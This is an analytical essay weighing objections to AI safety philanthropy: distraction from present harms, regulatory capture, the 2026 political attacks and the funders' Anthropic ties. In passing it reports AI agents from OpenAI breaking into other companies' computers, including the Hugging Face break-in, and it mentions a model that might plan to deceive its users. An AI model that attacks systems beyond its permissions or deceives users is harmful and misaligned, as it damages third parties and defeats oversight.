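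In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, arguing that one worry about AI usually reinforces another. The February result fits this claim, but overall the experiments are better evidence of no effect than of reinforcement.

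The experiments have two important limits. Participants gave their ratings just after reading five headlines, so the experiments don't test the effect of years of news coverage, which is what the critics are talking about. Participants could also give both extinction and bias nine out of ten, whereas newspaper editors have limited front-page space and must choose between stories.

Another test suggests that warnings about extinction don't have much effect on the public anyway. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested several messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to make people act, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. An EA Forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, likewise calls extinction the safety field's "least mobilising frame" and argues that concrete harms close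 to home move people to act.

Weiss-Blatt has welcomed findings like these. An issue of Weiss-Blatt's newsletter listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC* says that years of extinction narratives "failed to resonate" with the public. If so, those narratives can hardly have drawn the public away from other harms, and it is difficult to argue that the donors created a public panic.

The critics' best answer is that most of the money was never meant to persuade the public. Safety groups have only recently begun to pay for popular videos. The Inquirer reports that one paid YouTube collaboration got the campaign group ControlAI 1.6 million views, while everything on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000. For most of the past decade, donors were trying to persuade professors, officials and AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi did not test those audiences, so a legislator's staff could have lost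 interest in bias even though the public did not.

### Competition for grants, jobs and official time

Whether AI ethics groups lost grants depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to research on extinction risk from AI. The groups lose nothing if the donor would otherwise have spent the money on bed nets, but they could lose all of it if the donor had set it aside for AI work of any kind.

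Coefficient Giving's money is closer to the bed nets case. Its staff took up AI because they feared a global catastrophe, and they compared the cause with pandemics, farm animals and malaria. Little evidence suggests that they would have funded research on biased algorithms if they had never heard of existential risk.

AI ethics has other funders, and the attention to extinction in 2023 does not appear to have crowded out their giving at first. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the pause letter, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also gave DAIR a larger annual grant than before. That November, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on AI's present harms, though they set no timetable. Some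 of these decisions may have been under way before the letter, and nobody knows what the foundations would have given if extinction had not received this attention.

Both camps have far less money than the AI industry. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, report that civic safety initiatives, a category covering both present harms and extinction, receive less than 0.1% of global spending on AI. Even if one camp took all of the other's funding, it would make almost no difference to the companies they both want to restrain. Rogers and colleagues therefore see the division between the camps as a weakness.

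Attention can still affect funding over time. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that stories about AI help determine how governments fund research and how journalists present new technology. A government that hears mostly about loss of control may set up research programmes on that risk and never consider a programme on surveillance.

Crowding out is most plausible where the number of places is fixed. Jacob Metcalf, who studies AI's social effects at the research institute Data & Society, told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to the movement spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. "How much oxygen is that taking up?" he asked. A congressional office has few desks and limited time for briefings, so a fellow who cares about extinction may well take the place of one who cares about surveillance. But some offices might have had no AI expert without the fellowships,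 and a fellow who understands the technology can also help with a bill on deepfakes.

The agendas of international meetings are similarly limited. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and only one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already working on present harms. This is some evidence that existential risk displaced present harms, but President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs.

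The same is true of careers. Ahmed and colleagues' imaginary student was interested in ethics before finding the forums, and at another university might have gone to work on biased algorithms or at a bank. A researcher could find out by following people who narrowly won or narrowly missed a place on a safety fellowship and comparing how many in each group later worked on present harms, since the two groups should be much alike.

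### Misuse is a present risk, but so is bias

Defenders of the funders reply that the funders do pay for work on present dangers. One example is Redwood Research's work on the Hugging Face break-in, which had a real victim. The funders also support work to prevent misuse, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons.

This is a good reply to anyone who says the donors care only about the distant future, but a weak one to Gebru, whose examples are underpaid annotators and discriminatory systems. Those harms are less likely to grow into a catastrophe, so they mostly fall outside what the funders are looking for.

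Some philosophers would like to remove the boundary between AI safety and work on present harms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition on which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. Bias and invasions of privacy would then belong to the field as much as extinction does. They admit that this definition is in tension with how many safety researchers and organisations talk.

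Technical work on extinction risk and on present harms overlaps more than one would expect from the dispute. A tool that traces why a model gave an answer might reveal that the model plans to deceive its users or that it marks down loan applicants from poor districts. But a funder who wants to prevent extinction will choose where to use the tool first, and defining the field more broadly would not change that choice.

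### What the history of an idea can show

None of this settles whether the warnings about extinction are true. Suppose Hanna Berg, the invented shipping magnate, pays forty engineers to study whether a dam above a city could burst, and nobody pays for a study of the city's drinking water. The funding explains why there are forty experts on the dam and why nobody has tested the water. It perhaps also explains why most of the experts are worried, since worried engineers were the most likely to apply, so their agreement is weak evidence. But if one of them measures a crack in the dam, the crack is there no matter who paid for the survey.

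Warnings about AI predate these donors. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that more capable machines would bring the "catastrophe" of their dominance nearer. In a survey of machine learning researchers published in 2018, when these donors had spent far less on AI, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. That figure may be badly wrong, but the donors' money is a poor explanation for it. The break-ins of 2026 are firmer evidence, because anyone can examine what OpenAI's agents did.

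They also count against some of the critics' predictions. Metcalf said in 2024 that AI's future would be "much more mundane" than the movement imagined and that its ideology was "ungrounded in science". Two years later, AI agents were coordinating attacks on other companies' computers, which is far from extinction but not mundane.

The eugenics argument has a similar weakness. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed regression, the statistical method that Hoes and Gilardi used to test the distraction argument, but that is no reason to reject the method. Gebru and Torres can fairly reply that people pass on prejudice more easily through values than through equations. But to show that this happened here, they need evidence of what people in the movement believe and do now, which the history of its ideas doesn't provide.

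Who funds research on a problem doesn't determine whether the problem is real, and this applies to critics and defenders alike. For example, the Ford Foundation's funding of much of the research on biased algorithms doesn't make the bias less real.

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that high stakes can justify work on an unlikely danger, a point Karnofsky had also made. This is a good reason for someone to study extinction but a weaker reason for one group of donors to decide how many people do, because a reader who accepts it could still think the hundredth researcher would do more good working on surveillance.

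The field's history is more useful for finding questions that nobody funded. Ahmed described the study to Hendrix as a kind of contemporary history, written before people forget that the ideas that became mainstream had alternatives.

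## The objection that safety funding is a campaign for regulation

Critics on the right complain that the donors' money pays for a campaign to impose too many rules on AI, while scholars of AI ethics complain that it distracted legislators from rules that AI needs. The most prominent critic on the right is David Sacks, who co-hosts "All-In", a podcast by technology investors, and was Trump's "AI czar" for the president's first year back in office. According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), Sacks has left the White House but co-chairs the president's science council and still has direct access to Trump.

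In November 2025 Sacks argued on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he blamed effective altruist billionaires, including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, and relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research, which puts their spending at over $1 billion. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

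Neither figure supports him well. Weiss-Blatt's first tally, in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, covered an "ecosystem" of work on existential risk since 2014. The later total also includes money for studying the risk, so it is not a publicity budget. The poll compares two countries that differ in many other ways, including who controls the news. In the same polling, Canadians and the Dutch were about as sceptical as Americans.

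Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. If the donors had created the public's distrust, people would probably share the donors' reasons for it. A poll showed that by September 2026 most Americans did see some risk that AI would destroy humanity, but this was after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' computers.

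### The argument about regulatory capture

Sacks's better argument is that Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture, which means bending public rules to serve the firms or interests they should govern. This argument doesn't depend on anyone having fooled the public. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state rules that hurt start-ups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

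Extended to the donors, the argument goes like this:

1. Rules cost money, because developers have to test models, write reports and perhaps wait for approval.
2. Leading firms can bear these costs most easily.
3. The main safety donors have ties to one leading firm, since Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic.
4. The same donors fund groups that ask for rules.
5. The rules therefore serve Anthropic.
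6. China will not adopt the same rules, so they also weaken the United States.

The objection would work just as well if every donor and every Anthropic employee were sincerely afraid of AI. In March 2026 Sacks himself allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to keep out competitors, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026).

Fixed compliance costs favor large firms. Suppose testing and reporting cost every developer $10 million a year. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half.

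Legislators can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets safety reporting requirements only for large AI companies. Anthropic was the only major AI lab to endorse it, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. More of the large developers would probably have endorsed SB 53 if it protected them from competition.

Sacks's objection applies better to licensing. He says Anthropic wants a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release new models or sell advanced chips abroad. A large firm can sell its existing models while it waits for approval, but a start-up may run out of money. In August 2026 he criticised a plan, backed by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, for an agency modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, which the government supervises. Shortform's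 *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) summarises his view that the agency would end up approving models before release and protecting incumbents.

Licensing could be hardest on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A cautious regulator might refuse to approve them because their makers cannot recall them. They also compete with the models that Anthropic sells. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models. Three days later Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build powerful open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Anthropic's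 position suits its commercial interest, as Sacks would predict, but people who fear that criminals will misuse open models would probably take the same position.

### How much would rules help China?

Sacks has warned that "pessimism" could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). The risk from any rule depends largely on how long it delays American companies. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model worried White House officials enough that they considered reviewing the most advanced models before release. Basu reports that Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was far too long in AI. A fixed review would have delayed each American release by three months, but the delay would not have grown from one model to the next, because developers could have kept working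 during the reviews.

This case of companies shaping a rule is also better documented than anything Sacks has shown about the donors, although the companies may have been right about the delay.

A long slowdown would be riskier. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability would help. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American organisations of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down. If the American lead was less than a year, and American companies lost a year while Chinese ones carried on as before, China would overtake them.

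Many people who want a slowdown accept this point. Amodei's plan begins with common standards among democratic countries and aims at international agreements later. He also supports tighter chip controls, which would slow Chinese developers directly, yet Sacks considers a requirement for Washington's permission to sell chips "excessively heavy-handed". So the China argument is strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but much weaker against testing rules, and it may favour some of the controls Sacks dislikes.

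### The attacks of September 2026

The dispute intensified sharply after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. On 11 September the hosts of "All-In" spent much of an episode portraying the reaction as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

That weekend Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower development. He acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He proposed that companies collaborate on building advanced AI, coordinate their safety standards and let outside evaluators work inside them. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan, though Hassabis thought parts of it needed more work. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access its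 employees have.

On 14 September Trump phoned Huang during an on-stage interview at an "All-In" event and told him that "the whole thing is a hoax". By the next day the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Nolan and Forlini report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

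On 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). The same day, the Washington Examiner reported that Sacks had suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

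The memo about effective altruism began to circulate in the White House the following week. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House, so it is not an official White House memo. Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo and described it on 24 September, did not name the adviser. Sacks is also an outside adviser, but there is no good reason to attribute the memo to him.

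According to the memo, effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". Its phrase for the Amodeis' ties to the movement is "the Anthropic knot". The memo also covers abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but doesn't directly connect Amodei to any of them. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's supporters saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety.

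Very little of this criticism concerned regulatory capture. Michael and the memo's author were attacking the movement's values, but someone whose opinions about shrimp seem strange can still propose a sensible testing rule. Nolan and Forlini see the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider worries about AI before they turn into legislation. Their interpretation fits the timing, but the officials may also dislike the movement for the reasons they give.

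### The Stanford Review's chain of connections

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed attempt to show that effective altruists had planned the calls for an AI slowdown. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), its investigation, describes a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. It begins with *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, and traces the two nonprofits that helped organise the letter back to effective altruism and its donors.

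The signatories of the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the American government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. Wang begins by misdescribing the letter as a call for the government to slow AI development down, which would be more drastic. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more accurately described the tools as a way to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". Some signatories do want a slowdown now. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment beside the letter that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", but the other signatories did not sign that comment.

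The table sets out the rest of the chain.

| Link | What Wang cites evidence for | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| From the letter to two nonprofits | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI gave it "organizational support" | That the letter was part of a wider plan by effective altruists |
| From Guidelight to Page Hedley, one of its leaders | An EA Forum account since 2015, a talk at a movement conference in 2016, a post at Longview Philanthropy in 2024–2025 and a role advising the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | That Hedley was acting for these funders |
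| From Guidelight to Steven Adler, its founder | A past job at the Roots of Progress Institute, and a donation to a political committee funded largely by an Anthropic-backed group | That Adler is an effective altruist, or was working with Anthropic |
| From Encode to its donors | Encode publicly lists its supporters, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money | That the donors asked for the letter or shaped it |

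The evidence shows Hedley's long involvement in effective altruism. But Wang also mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, and this is misleading because the fund collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley worked at Longview.

The evidence about Adler is much weaker. Wang calls the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute a "fellow effective altruist" without giving a source. The institute promotes scientific and technological progress, so it is unlikely to be part of a plot to slow technology down. Adler also worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, which would be enough to explain an interest in AI regulation.

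Tallinn funds both Encode and other safety groups, but shared funding, shared belief and coordination are different things. Charities with the same funder can disagree about almost everything, and people who have never met can hold the same opinion about AI. Showing coordination would require evidence that they planned something together, such as emails, records of meetings or a grant made for the purpose.

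Wang has direct evidence of coordination only between the nonprofits and the letter's signatories, and nobody had hidden it. Every open letter with more than a thousand signatures needs somebody to organise it. Wang doesn't show that Moskovitz, Tallinn or their staff had any part in this one.

The dates partly support Wang's account. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 21 July, a week before the letter appeared with 1,171 signatures from rival companies. The organisers had probably started before the disclosure, so there may well have been a plan. But if they had, the letter did not begin as a way to exploit the break-in. The signatories do not mention the break-in in their statement.

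Wang's method would also implicate the Stanford Review. Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper, and Sacks edited it as a student. Someone could use these true facts to link the investigation to Sacks, but they would not show that he had asked for it.

The signatories are a further problem for Wang because they include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. These people do not depend on Coefficient Giving for their income, and they had to consider how their employers would react. Some may have encountered the movement's ideas years ago through people the donors funded, but being persuaded that way would not be evidence of a coordinated campaign.

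### Support from rivals and from both parties

Defenders of the donors point out that Altman, Musk and Hassabis joined Amodei in supporting new rules in September, which would have been foolish if the rules mainly helped Anthropic. Their support counts against the claim that the rules serve one firm. It doesn't refute the broader worry, because all four men run leading companies and might benefit from rules that kept newcomers out. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent evaluators but warned against letting "a handful of entities" control the process.

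In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a related objection but, unlike Sacks, wants regulation. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race whose speed Amodei proposes to control. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead. Karpf thinks Amodei should not have so much power, even if he is sincere. Sacks concludes that government should regulate less, whereas Karpf's argument supports having people outside the industry write the rules.

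Support for regulation is also bipartisan. Two days after the Hugging Face break-in was disclosed, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, each introduced an AI bill in the House of Representatives. Wang notes that Anthropic is among the top sources of both men's campaign money, so their bills are imperfect evidence of independent concern.

Better evidence comes from *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI also support it, so it did not arise entirely outside the field. Still, teachers and Christian leaders have their own reasons to want limits on AI, and they are unlikely to be trying to help Anthropic.

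Anthropic replies that it is not an effective altruist organisation. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined it early, says the movement is "not a theme of the organization". This is a reasonable answer to the memo but hardly affects the argument about capture, because a rule that protects Anthropic from competition would do so whatever its employees believed about charity. Anthropic gave a more relevant answer when it told The Philadelphia Inquirer that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

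Some groups that the donors fund have wanted stricter rules than Anthropic did. In 2024 Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it. Some safety groups want to stop the development of more powerful AI altogether, which would destroy much of what makes Anthropic valuable to investors. A donor who cared mainly about Anthropic's profits would be unwise to fund such campaigns.

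The donors' opponents have interests of their own. The New York Times examined Sacks's "dual roles" as a government adviser and a major technology investor, according to Michigan Public (2025). Sacks accused the newspaper of ignoring or misrepresenting the facts.

In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of their posts did not mention any payment. One openly labelled advertisement named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Model Republic belongs to a group that campaigns against AI companies, and much of its case is inferred from patterns. At most, its findings show that hidden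 influence is a problem on the industry's side too, which does not clear the safety donors.

### How a sincere campaign can help an incumbent

The economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and selfish people come to support the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in some American states. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed the legal shops for a day. The Baptists did not have to know any bootleggers, and exposing the bootleggers' profits would not have shown that drinking was harmless.

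Safety donors could be in the Baptists' position. Fixed costs favour large companies, Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, and safety donors fund groups that ask for regulation. These facts do not show that the donors want to help Anthropic, or that every rule they support would do so. But they could help it without meaning to, and rules they sincerely support could still force a start-up to close.

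Anthropic's proposals show how this might happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation in November and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them. A law that requires what one company already does costs that company little and its rivals more. Anthropic may have taken those steps because they make AI safer, and a law requiring them may be good for the same reason.

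Legislators therefore don't have to decide whether Amodei or Moskovitz is sincere. They can exempt small developers, use public money to pay for tests, and ask companies that have not signed any letters what a rule would cost them. They can also ask Anthropic which of the proposed rules it opposes. If a bill contains nothing that the leading company would rather avoid, they have good reason to examine it more closely.

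## The objection that the funders are tied to AI companies and the field is tied to the funders

Sacks and his allies fear that safety donors will use the government to help Anthropic. Many people who take AI risk seriously worry instead that the donors may be too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that safety researchers are too dependent on the donors to say so.

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement's closeness to AI companies leaves it unable to stop them. Williams also thinks the movement is too willing to let AI inherit the future, and wants humanists to lead instead. This second complaint is about beliefs. Some people in and around the field think it could be acceptable, or even good, for AI systems to succeed humanity one day, and people could hold or reject that view whether or not they own shares in AI companies.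 The complaint about closeness is easier to check because it concerns dates, shareholdings and grants.

### From a board seat to a shareholding

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but Karnofsky, who ran it, got a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he married later that year.

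The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. That year, Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board. In May, Anthropic raised $124 million from a group of investors led by Jaan Tallinn. The group included Moskovitz, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and a Swiss nonprofit that now makes grants as Macroscopic Ventures. Four of today's AI safety funders therefore have links to that investment round.

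The tie to OpenAI did not stop Toner, the funder's former employee, from joining three other directors in dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, although he returned within days and Toner lost her board seat. Close ties can therefore give safety-minded people some power over a company, at least until its staff and investors object. This is only weak reassurance about Anthropic, because Toner had no shares in OpenAI and no spouse working there.

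The ties to Anthropic involve both money and family. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. They have not named the nonprofit. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company the same year. A reference article from March 2026, *Coefficient Giving*, lists him beside Moskovitz, Tuna and Berger, apparently as a director of Coefficient Giving. If he still holds that post, an Anthropic employee helps govern the largest funder of AI safety.

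Moving the shares to a nonprofit removes the investor's chance of personal profit, but not every reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If the shares double in value, the nonprofit has twice as much to give away, so an altruistic investor might care about the price just as much as before.

### What the pledged shares are worth

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest stock market listing ever. Pollard puts its valuation at $1.5 trillion.

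The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic will put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. It also matches employees' gifts of shares, and about half of the staff take part in donation matching, according to Olson. For some early employees, the company gave three shares for every one they donated. eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that, with these programmes included, Anthropic says about a fifth of its shares will go to public benefit. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares are worth $300 billion, about 300 times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

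Most of this money is unlikely to go to AI safety. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes gifts from AI workers to improve the lives of farm animals after a popular podcast discussed the subject. One of Anthropic's founders plans to give to the Trump administration's savings accounts for children. Anthropic has suggested that its fund might pay people who lose work because of AI. But in *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026), Semafor expects the listings to bring tens of billions of dollars to the movement, and even a small share of that would be a large sum for a field as small as AI safety.

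The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so unlike an American charitable foundation, it will not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets every year or file public tax returns. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its shares for lobbying or political giving. These promises are sensible, but Anthropic would judge for itself whether it had kept them. It could also pay for research on AI policy without breaking them, because such research isn't lobbying.

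Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told eNCA that these organisations tend to move their programmes "toward where the money is". Laura McGarry, a fundraising consultant, said the charities most likely to benefit are those that already know the newly rich. In AI safety, these are often groups whose staff have worked with Anthropic's employees, shared houses with them or gone to the same conferences.

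### When AI shares fall

Berger told Smith in September that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings could add about $40 billion a year to American giving. He was restating Nan Ransohoff's estimate, in which donors spend a tenth of $370 billion each year. The $40 billion covers all causes, and Berger pointed out that it would still be less than 10% of American philanthropy. The estimate also depends on OpenAI, which now plans to list in 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Many of Anthropic's employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

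The price could change a great deal by then. On the first day of trading, the shares rose from an offer price of $83 to as high as $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at about $97. A holding worth $100 billion at the offer price was therefore worth about $139 billion at the day's peak and $117 billion at the close. American share indexes fell to a seven-month low the same day because investors were worried about AI.

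Falling share prices have cut this kind of giving before. In 2022, after technology shares dropped, Open Philanthropy gave $350 million to GiveWell's recommendations instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned.

Unlike the need for bed nets, the need for AI oversight might grow when technology shares fall. Suppose a group that tests AI models spends $20 million a year and gets $12 million from people who give away a fixed proportion of their AI shares. If the shares lose half their value, the group loses $6 million, or 30% of its budget. That may not matter much if the shares fell because AI was improving slowly, since there would be less to test. But if they fell because an AI system had caused a disaster, or because a price war had pushed companies to take less care, the group would have to lay off testers when they were most useful. TNW describes independent scrutiny of the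 leading AI companies as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

Donors can reduce this risk by selling shares early and promising cash for several years, as Coefficient Giving has done with its grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI. They give up some money if the shares then rise. For a group that examines AI companies, a smaller but steadier income is probably better.

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. It will now normally donate any shares it gets this way to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The policy is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work independent, so that neither it nor Good Ventures has a financial interest in the companies it funds.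 The foundation does not expect any cash from the shares for some time.

This is a good safeguard, because a malaria charity has no say over AI rules, but it has two gaps. The promise concerns Coefficient Giving's own investments, so it does not obviously cover the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved in 2025. Coefficient Giving has also supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years. If valuable shares allowed it to make smaller grants to the charity, it would have more money for other causes and would still benefit a little from a higher share price.

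### Paying the people who check the companies

One critic inside the movement has described how these ties could weaken oversight without anyone intending it. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was important, and some went to work for AI companies, where they became rich as the companies became enormously valuable. They now give to causes the movement recommends, including groups that evaluate AI companies and propose rules for them. As a result, much of the money for overseeing Anthropic could soon come from people who own part of it.

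This can have an effect without any donor threatening anyone. Employees will naturally like research that fits their own view of AI safety, which they have partly learned at work. A group that improves Anthropic's safety tests will seem useful to them, while one that wants a court to shut down the company's data centres may seem naive. After several years of donations made on this basis, the first group could have 100 staff and the second five. The critic calls this a form of regulatory capture, and counts a group as captured once its funding weakens its ability to publish findings that would hurt its donors, even if it has never had any such findings.

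That definition is rather broad. Company auditors also take money from the firms they examine, and most people still think they are worth having. But the law requires companies to hire auditors and sets rules for their independence. A group that evaluates AI models has no such protection if its donors lose interest.

A donor's good intentions could make the problem worse. Suppose an evaluator is about to publish a report that would lower Anthropic's share price by 5%. If the pledged shares are worth $300 billion, charities would lose $15 billion on paper. At $5,000 for each life saved with bed nets, that is three million lives, although nobody could buy that many nets at that price. A shareholder who had pledged the money to malaria charities could sincerely believe that delaying the report was the kinder choice, while an ordinary shareholder who wanted a delay would know that the motive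 was selfish.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that thousands of separate donors share a single bias. Pollard reports that Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and some of them may well want the company to slow down or stop. Berger told Smith that the employees are just a "bunch of individuals" and that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But individuals who ask the same few advisers where to give can end up funding the same few groups, and Coefficient Giving hopes to be one of those advisers.

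Tallinn's example shows that a person can own AI shares and still fund efforts to bring in tough regulation. He led Anthropic's 2021 investment round, yet his priorities as a donor include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and ways to switch AI systems off. Several of these would restrict Anthropic and could reduce the value of his investment. It is uncertain whether many other shareholders will fund such efforts, and Tallinn's main fund expects to give only about $30 million in 2026.

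The critic makes predictions that can be tested over the next five years. If the argument is right, money from Anthropic shares should grow to more than about 40% of the income of AI safety nonprofits, and groups that have recommended binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. The critic will admit to being wrong if most of the money comes from outside the industry and the groups it supports win binding limits on Anthropic. But slow growth among the stricter groups could have other causes, such as weak research or poor management, so a fairer test would compare groups of similar size and quality that differ mainly in how much they want to restrict Anthropic.

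### How concentrated the money is

Researchers who dislike one donor's views can seek funding elsewhere if there are enough other donors. The table is based on a mid-2026 tally of AI safety funders, and many of its figures are estimates. The last column gives each funder's known connection to an AI company.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 forecast | Connection to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
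| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Depends on the donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Owns 26% of OpenAI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Tallinn, its main donor, invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Schmidt invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
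| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | Early money from Tallinn and Moskovitz |
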